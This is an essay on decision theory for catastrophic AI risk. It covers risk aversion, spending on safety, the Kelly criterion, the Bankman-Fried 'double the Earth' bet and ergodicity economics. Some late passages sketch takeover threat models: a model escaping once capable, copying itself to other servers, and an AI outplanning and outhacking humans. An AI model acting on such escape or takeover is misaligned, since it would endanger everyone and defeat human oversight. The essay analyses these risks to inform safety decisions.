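The planner discounts the future at 3% a year, so people who care about their distant descendants will not find it cautious. At a curvature of 1.5, it rejects a 0.3% risk of immediate extinction but would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that date carries only about 0.28% of the total weight.

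Risk aversion changes Bostrom's results much less when he applies the curve to quality-adjusted years of life instead of consumption. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, where estimates range from about 0.15 to 0.35. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus for winning. At this curvature they should refuse, because doubling a lifespan justifies at most a 40% risk of death. But launching now rather than never offers 35 times as many years, so risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, risk aversion also lowers the risk at the best date only somewhat.

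Bostrom and Jones therefore differ mostly about what AI would provide. If a successful AI gave people 1,400-year lives in Jones's second model, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would be about 50% with the 1% discount rate and 93% without it. A person who expects AI to bring mainly wealth has a strong reason for caution, but one who expects it to stop ageing can be quite averse to risk and still accept a dangerous launch. The weak point in Bostrom's calculation is that his curvature comes from research on lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether people would value their tenth century as much as that curvature implies.

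### How much to pay for a lower risk

Risk aversion also affects how much a society should give up for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person (1% × $10 million), more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger would arrive within 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5–10% of income every year until then, provided the money removed the risk.

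The best amount to spend depends on how effective the spending is, which is hard to estimate. In the main version of his model, which has a curvature of 2, the risk is 1% over a decade and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, or the original risk were 0.1%, it would be best to spend nothing.

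Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting just one future generation as large as the present one raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly by limiting their economic activity, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. But lost output is a cost, just as research spending is, so the same calculation can be used to value a slowdown in AI. A slowdown that removed one percentage point of risk would be worth up to $100,000 per American in lost income, while one that only postponed the danger would be worth much less.

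Growiec and Prettner find an even greater willingness to pay. Under log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so the sacrifice would set people back by only about seven years of growth.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

All these models represent caution by having each extra unit of consumption or lifespan add less utility than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can also be cautious about risk itself, even if every extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of choosing 30 units of something, perhaps years of healthy life, for certain over a 50% chance of 100. Most people would consider this choice reasonable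 even if each unit added the same utility.

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvements step by step. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, ordinary expected utility can be written in the same way. With outcomes ranked from worst to best, it equals

*u*₁ + *p*₂(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *p*₃(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …,

where *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, *p*₃ the probability of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. Buchak replaces each of these probabilities with *r*(*p*). The function *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk, and it rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) might be *p*². A 50% chance of 100 units then counts as 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is less than 30.

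With the same function, a 95% chance of survival counts as 0.95², or about 90%, so a 5% risk of ruin counts almost as much as a 10% risk. This lowers the earlier thresholds. The highest acceptable risk for infinite wealth at a curvature of 2 falls by about half, from 14% to 7%, but the threshold for launching superintelligence now rather than never falls only from 97% to 83%, which is still high.

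### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew aims his argument at longtermists, who prioritize ensuring that humanity has a long future and that it goes well. He describes four possible futures: a billion years of great happiness, a mediocre future, extinction within a century, and a billion years of misery. He gives the long happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the long miserable one 1 in 10 million. In his example, the misery would be as bad as the happiness would be good.

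Lowering the risk of extinction makes all three other futures slightly more likely. An expected-utility maximizer welcomes this, because the happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², however, the happy future's weight shrinks to 1 in 10 billion, while the miserable future's weight doubles to 1 in 5 million. The miserable future then outweighs the happy one, so raising the chance of extinction scores better than lowering it. Pettigrew does not endorse that conclusion. He expects many readers to reject the longtermist's moral assumptions because of it, but he remains agnostic.

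One of the three replies Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* concerns whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew suggests combining the attitudes of everyone affected and giving more weight to the cautious. He imagines a lead hiker who must decide in bad weather whether to keep climbing for a great view when some of the group would rather go down. It seems clear that the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree, but think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this better. Either explanation would count against AI developers who risk other people's lives.

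They also argue that combining people's attitudes to risk breaks down when a decision affects who will exist. Suppose a couple could have a child now, whose life would be a gamble and who would grow up cautious, or a different child later, whose life would be secure but who would grow up to love risk. By the cautious child's attitude, the couple should have waited, and by the other child's, they should not have, so whichever child they have, they chose wrongly by that child's attitude. This is a serious problem for combining attitudes, but it does not affect someone who is cautious on their own account.

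The most practical reply is that even a very cautious person should work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of a good future than the chance of extinction. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire, since it would probably require violence and might cause the misery it was meant to prevent. This is a good reason not to hasten extinction, but it does not fully answer Pettigrew, because on his numbers an extremely cautious person would still see no benefit in a policy that only lowered the risk of extinction and left the balance between happy and miserable futures unchanged.

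The effect of risk aversion on AI decisions therefore depends on what a loss of control would be like. If the worst case is quick extinction, giving extra weight to bad outcomes always favours a lower risk of extinction, but if it is permanent servitude, preventing servitude comes first. A slower pace that made people less likely to lose control would reduce both dangers, but a pause that required a permanent dictatorship to enforce it might replace the danger of extinction with that of servitude.

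## The Kelly criterion and bets that stake everything

A player can repeatedly bet everything on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, doubling the money on heads and losing all of it on tails. Each toss multiplies the expected value of the player's fortune by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so someone who maximizes expected value always tosses again. After ten tosses the expected fortune is 1.22 times the original, but the player has any money left only if all ten tosses came up heads. The chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12% (about 1 in 840), and the fortune would then be 1,024 times the original.

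### Double or nothing with the Earth

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then offered him a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the two Earths could never interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. When Cowen asked whether repeating the bet would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

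FTX collapsed ten months later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) relays a courtroom report in which the judge described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. The fraud does not refute the argument, which is correct in some situations.

The blog post *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a case where it makes sense to keep staking everything. All 1,024 residents of a town have a fatal parasite, and a pharmacist will cure one of them, chosen at random, for each gold coin. The town has one coin, and the pharmacist offers double-or-nothing bets with a 51% chance of winning. If the town doesn't bet, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. If it keeps betting everything until it can cure everyone or goes broke, each has a 1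 in 840 chance, so every resident should want the town to play.

The post still rejects Cowen's bet, because a new life may not fully make up for a destroyed one and because Bankman-Fried would be choosing for billions of people who disagree. But the bet can be changed to get around both objections, for example if the prize is a million Earths at even odds and 60% of the world's voters want to play. The post's author admits to having no answer to that version.

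The town has a better strategy if the pharmacist is willing to keep playing. A commenter calculated that staking only one coin at a time would give the town about a 4% chance of eventually saving everyone, over 30 times its chance if it staked everything. Staking everything is best only when the number of rounds is limited.

### The price of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any rule for refusing such bets at some point has serious drawbacks, even though refusing seems sensible. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth taking. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, which leaves less than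 one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra years, and dies that night.

Under a reckless theory, every swap is worth making, so for any sure thing, however good, and any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Under a timid theory, one of the swaps is not worth making, however large the prize. The only other option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

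Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, and the most common forms of utilitarianism set no limit on the value of creating good lives. Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives less weight to small probabilities, but it does not prevent this recklessness, because a large enough prize still makes up for the lower weight.

Timidity has stranger implications than it first appears to. A timid theory might hold that no larger prize could make up for a drop from a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance. If the original gamble is changed so that a win saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people otherwise, it has clearly improved. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and later changes follow the same pattern. After a thousand changes, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and nothing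 otherwise. Every change looked like an improvement, but under the timid theory the result is no better than the original gamble.

Timid views usually put an upper limit on value, which makes the importance of helping people depend on events that no one can influence. If enough good lives had already existed in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. Recklessness implies that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas find both options implausible, but they are not inclined to give up transitivity either.

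A person can refuse Cowen's coin without being committed to timidity. A gambler with log utility of money would refuse a 49% risk of losing nearly all their money for a chance to double it, but would accept the same risk for a large enough prize. The devil's offers are harder to refuse. If each frontier training run adds a small risk in return for a large gain, a series of runs could resemble those offers more than the coin.

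### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated. Suppose the gambler wins with probability *p* at even money and stakes the same fraction *f* of their wealth every time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After *n* rounds with *w* wins, it has grown by a factor of

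(1 + *f*)ʷ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʷ.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by *n* gives the growth rate per round. Over many rounds the share of wins settles at *p*, so the growth rate approaches

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is the expected logarithm of the growth in a single round. It peaks where its derivative, *p*/(1 + *f*) − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), equals zero, which gives

*f* = 2*p* − 1.

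With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of their wealth each time. With Bankman-Fried's 51%, they should stake 2%, and their money would take about 3,500 rounds to double.

The following table compares four stakes over 100 rounds of the 60% bet. The typical result is the median:

| Share of wealth staked each round | Expected multiple after 100 rounds | Typical multiple |
|---|---|---|
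| 10% | 7 | 4.5 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The expected multiple keeps rising with the stake, but beyond 20% the typical result gets worse. Someone who repeatedly stakes 40% usually loses money, even though each bet strongly favours them, because a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The large expected multiples in the lower rows come from a few very lucky runs.

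Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly formula and rejected it. Constantin recounts in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that he said he would stake about five times the Kelly amount on one long-shot bet. He reasoned that an ordinary person has little use for a second billion dollars, but a donor who wants to end tropical diseases can use trillions. Constantin replies that a donor's money also has diminishing returns, since the best projects get funded first. She adds that he misunderstood where Kelly's logarithm comes from. It comes from repeated betting, not from an assumption that people value money logarithmically. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies.

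### Whether growth is the right goal

The reply about diminishing returns is convincing, but the claim that Kelly's rule needs no assumption about what people value is only half right, as the economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, a reprint of a 1979 paper), Samuelson concedes that the Kelly gambler will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays, but he still prefers to act on his own tastes for risk.

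His point is that a strategy can finish ahead nearly every time and still be worse by a person's own standards, because how often it wins doesn't reflect the size of the wins and losses. Over 100 rounds of the 60% bet, a Kelly gambler is almost certain to finish ahead of someone who stakes everything. But a person who values every dollar equally would still prefer to stake everything, because the average result is 83 million. A more cautious person would stake less than Kelly recommends. At a utility curvature of 2, the best stake is 10%, half the Kelly amount, no matter how many rounds remain.

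Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's strategy in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, noting that it maximizes the median result and minimizes the time it takes to reach a large goal. He also admits that it calls for enormous stakes when a bet looks very favourable, so a mistaken estimate of the odds can lead to very large losses.

The Kelly strategy's long-run advantage may also come too late to matter. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that the strategy can dominate in a moderate number of plays when the risk is low but may take far longer for risky ventures. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives a Kelly gambler a 9.3% chance of having lost at least half their money even after 100 rounds of the 60% bet. The chance is 0.58% for someone who stakes 8% of their money each time. For this reason, the post recommends staking between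 a fifth and a half of the Kelly amount.

Readers of another post, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, argued over whether going all in is irrational. One complained that a gambler who does so keeps playing until everything is gone. Another replied that if the game ended after 100 rounds, the gambler would almost certainly be broke, but would have known that from the start and would have no reason for regret. The second reader suggested that we find this absurd because no real person values money as this gambler does. The first reader came to agree, and added that a Kelly gambler with no plan to stop never spends the winnings either.

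Samuelson is right that rationality doesn't require anyone to maximize growth. But defenders of the Kelly criterion are also right that most people who bet repeatedly would be happier with Kelly's results than with Bankman-Fried's. Applying the rule to AI requires explaining why civilization should care about its long-run growth and what it means to stake only part of civilization.

### Nuclear power and AI

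Scott Alexander's blog post *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023) brought the Kelly criterion into the debate about AI. It responded to *Should GPT exist?* by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson recalled that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world. In his view, they made nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped create today's climate crisis. He suggested that people who want to stop AI might be making the same mistake.

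Alexander agreed about nuclear power and thought technology in general an excellent bet, but he objected that no one should stake everything on a single bet, even an excellent one. If a society tries ten technologies like nuclear power and each has an even chance of going badly, some people die in accidents and everyone else benefits from the successes. If it tries ten technologies that could each destroy the world, at the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. Past success with technologies that put only part of civilization at risk is therefore poor evidence for risking all of it.

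Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misused Kelly. Some made Samuelson's point, that a person who valued every gain equally should bet everything. Others objected to the even odds in his example, on which his conclusion largely depends. If each technology carried a 1% risk instead, ten of them would leave about a 90% chance of survival. One reader doubted that the distinction would have helped in the 1970s, because opponents of nuclear power probably feared it as much as Alexander fears AI. That is a serious practical problem, since Alexander's rule requires people to know in advance which technologies could be fatal.

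The most interesting reply was that refusing a technology is also a bet. One reader argued that civilization can pursue a technology to many degrees, but that rejecting it completely stakes everything on the belief that it would do more harm than good. Another suggested that AI might be needed to deal with other threats. Aaronson takes a similar view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He gives around a 2% chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, and about the same or a higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. He favours going ahead with extreme caution.

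In Kelly's casino this reply would be wrong, because a gambler who sits out a round keeps all their money. It is right if the gambler slowly loses money even while sitting out, which is the position of a civilization that faces other threats to its survival. If AI would prevent as much risk as it creates, refusing it makes nobody safer. But the reply is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay, because a civilization that declines to build AI this decade can still build it in the next, while one that is destroyed by AI cannot try again.

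### A logarithm with a floor

The Kelly criterion rejects any bet with a positive probability of losing everything. It maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which stays minus infinity when multiplied by any positive probability. A strict follower of Kelly would therefore refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin even if success would end all disease. This is the most extreme form of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

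The absolute answer is also useless in practice, because every available option carries some risk of extinction. Stopping AI development and a launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone both score minus infinity, so the formula cannot rank them. One could break the tie by choosing the option with the lowest probability of ruin, but that amounts to Bostrom's maxim of minimizing existential risk and doesn't use Kelly's logarithm.

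A different repair is to assume that the worst outcome leaves something behind. Let the size of civilization today be 1. Success multiplies it by *B*, and failure, which has probability *x*, leaves a share *s*. The gamble raises the expected logarithm if

(1 − *x*) ln *B* + *x* ln *s* > 0,

which means that the risk has to satisfy

*x* < ln *B* / (ln *B* + ln(1/*s*)).

If the worst case leaves one survivor out of eight billion people, ln(1/*s*) is 22.8, and the highest acceptable risk is ln *B*/(ln *B* + 22.8). The table compares this with milder disasters:

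| Worst case | Highest acceptable risk for doubling civilization | For multiplying it by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of civilization lost | 99% | 99.8% |
| Half lost | 50% | 87% |
| 90% lost | 23% | 67% |
| 99% lost | 13% | 50% |
| One survivor in eight billion | 3% | 17% |

The table quantifies Alexander's contrast. Under this rule, a technology that could at worst destroy 1% of civilization is worth trying at almost any odds, while one that could destroy nearly all of it must be about 97% safe for a possible doubling to justify the risk. The table is not a guide to ethics because it treats deaths as if they were lost savings, and few people would accept a coin toss between doubling civilization and killing half of humanity.

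Bankman-Fried's 49% risk is about 16 times the limit for a doubling. A million Earths at even odds would still be unacceptable, because the highest acceptable risk for that prize is 38%. Only a prize of at least eight billion Earths would justify a 50% risk. Aaronson has said he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That would fit this rule if the answers were worth as much as enlarging civilization by about 60%.

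The floor of one in eight billion is the weak point, because it is only a device for keeping the logarithm finite. Extinction leaves no survivors, and a single survivor could not rebuild anything. But the result is not very sensitive to the floor, since squaring the eight billion would only cut the acceptable risk roughly in half. The formula is the same as the one behind Jones's results for log utility, except that Jones has 6 in place of 22.8. His figure is based on the value people place on their own lives, so it is better evidence about their preferences than a count of the world's population. Using it would raise the acceptable risk for a doubling from 3% to 10%.

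Adding the floor turns an extremely cautious rule into a reckless one. However small the share that survives, a big enough prize justifies any risk short of certainty. The rule also fails to keep a civilization safe over a long series of bets. Suppose that each training run would double civilization and that developers always accept the highest risk the rule allows. The limit is 1 in 34 for the first doubling, 1 in 35 for the second and 1 in 36 for the third. The chance of ruin reaches 23% after ten doublings and 50% after 33. Ruin is eventually certain even though the rule allows every step, because the risks shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite.

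The formula allows the same 23% for ten doublings as for a single leap to a civilization 1,024 times as large. So someone who follows it has no reason to prefer small steps to a big one unless the small steps lower the total risk.

### Whether civilization can stake only part of itself

A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion bets heavily when the odds are good. If AI had a 97% chance of doubling whatever part of civilization people exposed to it, and a 3% chance of destroying that part, people following the formula would expose 94%. If the bet failed, civilization would survive only if the other 6% was really out of danger.

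One of Alexander's readers thought that AI development already works this way. The reader argued that AI research is many separate projects rather than one, such as the chess program Stockfish, the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, so society can try some of them, see the results, and raise or lower its stake. This describes AI's past quite well, since a malfunctioning chess program only loses games, and even a faulty chatbot harms only some of its users.

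It is less clear that the same approach works for loss of control. Dividing one leap with a 3% risk of ruin into ten steps with a 0.3% risk each leaves the total risk almost unchanged. Smaller steps help if developers notice trouble after one step and can stop or make the next one safer. They help much less if the danger appears only once a model is capable enough to escape, because developers could not have learned from earlier, weaker models how it would behave.

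Limiting a model's release has a similar weakness. A company that gives a new model to a thousand customers instead of a billion people cuts the harm from bad medical advice or faulty code by a factor of up to a million. But a model that can break into other companies' servers and copy itself there endangers everyone, however few customers it has. A limited release may well make ruin less likely, because the model has fewer chances to escape and fewer people can misuse it, but in Kelly's terms this improves the odds of the bet without reducing the stake.

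Exposure also grows as people come to depend on AI. Another reader compared this to American cities, which planners rebuilt so thoroughly around the car that residents had few alternatives when the drawbacks became obvious. A country that ran half its power grid, hospitals and armed forces without AI would have something to fall back on after a serious failure, much as a gambler keeps money in the bank. That reserve would help in a disaster caused by AI breaking down. Against an AI trying to take control, it would help only if the AI could not reach it, and nobody has shown how to protect millions of people and the means to rebuild from a system that is better than they are at planning and hacking.

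## Ergodicity economics: averaging over time instead of over possible worlds

Samuelson's objection to the Kelly criterion was that nobody is obliged to care about long-run growth. The physicist Ole Peters offers a reason to care that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. An expected value averages over every possible outcome, but a person lives through only one. Peters (2019) therefore judges a gamble by what happens to a single player over time. His approach, called ergodicity economics, appeals to some people who worry about extinction, because humanity also has only one history and can't start again.

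### A coin with a rising average and shrinking fortunes

In Peters's standard example, a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But in a long series about half the tosses come up tails, and one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round, so a typical player loses about 5% per round.

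The gap appears after two tosses. Of four players with average luck, one ends up with 2.25 times the original sum, two with 0.9 times and one with 0.36 times. The average is 1.10 times the original sum, but three of the four have lost money. In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins (2024) simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and tossed the coin 100 times. They finished with an average of $22,303, but the median player had 52 cents and 86% had lost money.

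The ensemble average, or expected value, is the average across many parallel histories at one moment. The time average is the average along one history over a long time. A quantity is ergodic if the two are equal. The share of heads is ergodic, since a thousand people who each toss a coin once and one person who tosses it a thousand times will both see heads about half the time. Wealth in Peters's game is not ergodic.

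Peters points out that the ensemble average can become real if players pool their money. Suppose that several players each toss their own coin and share the total equally after every round:

| Players who share | Typical change in wealth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4% |
| Unlimited | +5% |

Three people who pool their money can get rich from a game that would make each of them poor if they played alone. Peters later explained insurance in a similar way. An insurance policy can't raise the expected wealth of both buyer and seller, because one's gain is the other's loss, but it can make the wealth of both grow faster over time.

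### Growth in place of a utility function

Peters starts with choices that involve no luck. A person choosing between a job that pays $12,000 a year and one that pays $2,000 a month compares dollars per unit of time. A person choosing between savings accounts that pay 4% a year and 1% a month compares percentages per unit of time. The measures of growth differ because wages add to wealth, while interest multiplies it.

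In general, if *x* is wealth and *t* is time, Peters defines the growth rate as

*g* = Δ*v*(*x*)/Δ*t*,

where Δ means "change in" and the function *v* is chosen so that *g* would be constant if there were no luck involved. For additive changes *v*(*x*) = *x*, and for multiplicative changes *v*(*x*) = ln *x*. Peters then adds chance and recommends the option with the highest time-average growth rate. With additive gambles, this is the option with the highest expected wealth. With multiplicative ones, it is the option with the highest expected logarithm of wealth.

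The function *v* therefore serves as a utility function, but it comes from the way wealth changes, not from the player's personality. Economists would call someone who maximizes expected wealth indifferent to risk, and someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth cautious. In Peters's theory, the same person does both, depending on the game. He suggests that people may differ less than their circumstances do.

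For multiplicative gambles, Peters's rule and Kelly's are the same. Under both, a player who can choose the stake should risk a quarter of their wealth on each toss of Peters's coin, which makes a typical fortune grow by about 0.6% per round. Peters credits Kelly and several earlier writers with the mathematics, and says his own modest contribution is to frame it as a question of ergodicity. He adds a different justification for the rule and a way to extend it to other kinds of growth.

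The extension to additive gambles offers less protection from ruin than one might expect. Collins also simulated players who started with $100 and won $50 or lost $40 on each toss. This game is ergodic, with an average gain of $5 per toss, so a player following the growth rule would play. After 100 tosses, 87% of the players were ahead. But more than half had fallen below zero at some point, and in real life many of them would have had to stop there. Whether or not a game is ergodic, a rule for avoiding ruin has to explicitly include the point of no return.

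### Do people bet this way?

Peters's theory can be tested by comparing how cautious people are in additive and multiplicative games. People with fixed utility functions should be equally cautious in both, while people who maximize growth should have a utility curvature of 0 in additive games (no risk aversion) and 1 in multiplicative games (log utility).

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested 18 people in Copenhagen on two days. Each participant started each day with about $155 and learned by observation how nine abstract images changed that sum. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied the total by anything from about a half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each a coin toss between two images. They did not see the results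 as they played. At the end of each day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to the participant's money.

The most likely curvature was 0.15 in the additive game and 1.15 in the multiplicative one, and every participant became more cautious in the multiplicative game. The theory fits less well on a simpler measure, which looks only at choices where the two utility functions favoured different gambles. Participants followed log utility in these choices 72% of the time in the multiplicative game, as predicted. In the additive game they split almost evenly, although the theory predicted they would mostly follow expected wealth. Meder and colleagues claim only that growth-maximizing behaviour is possible in some people under specific laboratory conditions.

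Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticized a preliminary version of the experiment in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, a reply to Peters. Participants received only the final payout, so treating each choice as if it were paid out separately was a mistake. The result of many multiplications is also harder to foresee than the result of many additions, and people tend to be more cautious when they don't know the odds. That alone could explain the difference between the two days.

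*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment that answered some of these criticisms. The study was preregistered and analysed the choices of 58 people. Participants could see their wealth on the screen, every choice changed it immediately, and the final payment was proportional to it. The estimated curvature was 0.10 in the additive game and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, and it was higher in the multiplicative game for every participant. Personality still mattered, because people who were more cautious than others in one game tended to be more cautious in the other.

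Collins, who had criticized the first experiment, called this "a strong result" when a draft appeared in 2024, though he still had doubts. Participants were betting on images instead of stated amounts, and the payment scheme capped their winnings. They also seemed to maximize growth within the game, even though they could take the money home and invest it. Someone trying to grow their total wealth would have treated both games as small additions to it. The participants' narrow focus therefore needs a psychological explanation, which Peters hoped to avoid.

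There is now good evidence that people bet differently when gains and losses compound, but it is less clear how widely this holds outside the laboratory. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found the effect only when people had to decide quickly, according to Skjold and colleagues. Peters co-wrote the 2026 paper, and another of its authors also worked on the first experiment. Even a perfect replication would not settle how people should bet, because it would show only how they do bet.

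### The economists' objections

Peters claims that mainstream economics assumes ergodicity everywhere, and calls this "a pernicious error". Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory works even if nobody receives the average, they argue, and it applies just as well to one person making a single choice, where there is nothing to average over time. They also reject Peters's suggestion that the theory requires parallel universes, since people imagine outcomes that never happen whenever they make a decision under uncertainty.

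They are right about this. The economist Roger Farmer notes in *The Peters Paradox* that a person with log utility would refuse Peters's bets anyway. The coin is a problem only for people who maximize expected wealth, and economists long ago gave that up as a general account of behaviour.

Peters accepts that the two theories can produce identical equations. He objects that expected utility theory can't explain where the utility function comes from, whereas his own theory derives it from the way wealth grows. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, by his research group, more mildly describes the approach as "an interpretation of expected-utility theory", which is a much easier claim to defend.

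The theory works less well for short games. Doctor and colleagues imagine a person with $10,000 who must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides the person's wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying the person's wealth by ten, and otherwise destroys practically all of it, so the chance of ending with $10 million is better than 99.9%. Almost anyone would choose the second, but the first has the higher average growth rate because the rare loss in the second is enormous on a logarithmic scale.

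If three rounds are too few for a time average to mean anything, as a defender could say, then the theory doesn't cover three-round gambles, and it is hard to say how many rounds would be enough. The distinction between single and repeated gambles is also unclear. Two tosses of Peters's coin are equivalent to one gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. A player who cares only about the final sum has no reason to treat the two descriptions differently.

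Critics and proponents of ergodicity economics still largely disagree. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe it as traditional growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification", and argue that no general theory of risky decisions can leave out psychology. Peters and ten co-authors responded in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They say that Ford and Kay mistakenly assume the theory applies only once all measurable uncertainty has disappeared, and that its predictions have differed from those of expected utility theory in experiments. Ford and Kay replied that their criticism "remains unanswered".

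Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, goes further and says that the programme has produced no falsifiable implications. This is overstated, because the laboratory studies tested numerical predictions that could have turned out wrong. The objection about short games is more serious, and it matters most for decisions about extinction, because humanity could not recover from a single mistake.

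### Humanity's single history

One supporter of Peters's approach has applied it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often relies on expected value. He considers a button that has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Each press multiplies expected happiness by 1.8. He simulated 500 worlds in which the button was pressed repeatedly, and the last one ended in round 59. He thinks no one who cared about consequences would agree to 200 presses. He concludes that longtermists should stop relying on expected value when gambles are repeated and their effects multiply.

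In his more realistic example, funders support laboratories that search for dangerous viruses in order to develop vaccines early. Each grant could have a high expected value, but every additional laboratory raises the risk of a leak, so a funder who judged the grants one at a time might make a catastrophe more likely while trying to prevent one. He thinks his approach lets people refuse such gambles without being averse to risk or caring less about the future. He admits that it doesn't settle whether to press the button once.

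One reader replied that this is only an argument against being risk-neutral. After 200 presses, the world has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of still existing, but expected happiness is around 10⁵¹ times as high as at the start. A risk-neutral person should accept all 200 presses, and anyone who finds that absurd is risk-averse, which expected utility theory already allows. Among several technical objections, another reader said that ergodicity economics can't compare different kinds of gambles. It uses dollars per round to measure a bet that wins $2 or loses $1, but percentage growth to measure a bet that might multiply a fortune by 100, so it has no common scale for ranking them.

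The argument cannot persuade a risk-neutral person. The supporter's suggestion that extinction is an infinite loss, because it destroys a future with no end, also fails. If the hazard rate stays constant at 0.1% a year and each year has the same value, the expected future is worth only 1,000 years. The total becomes infinite only if the value of each year grows at least as fast as the chance of surviving to that year falls.

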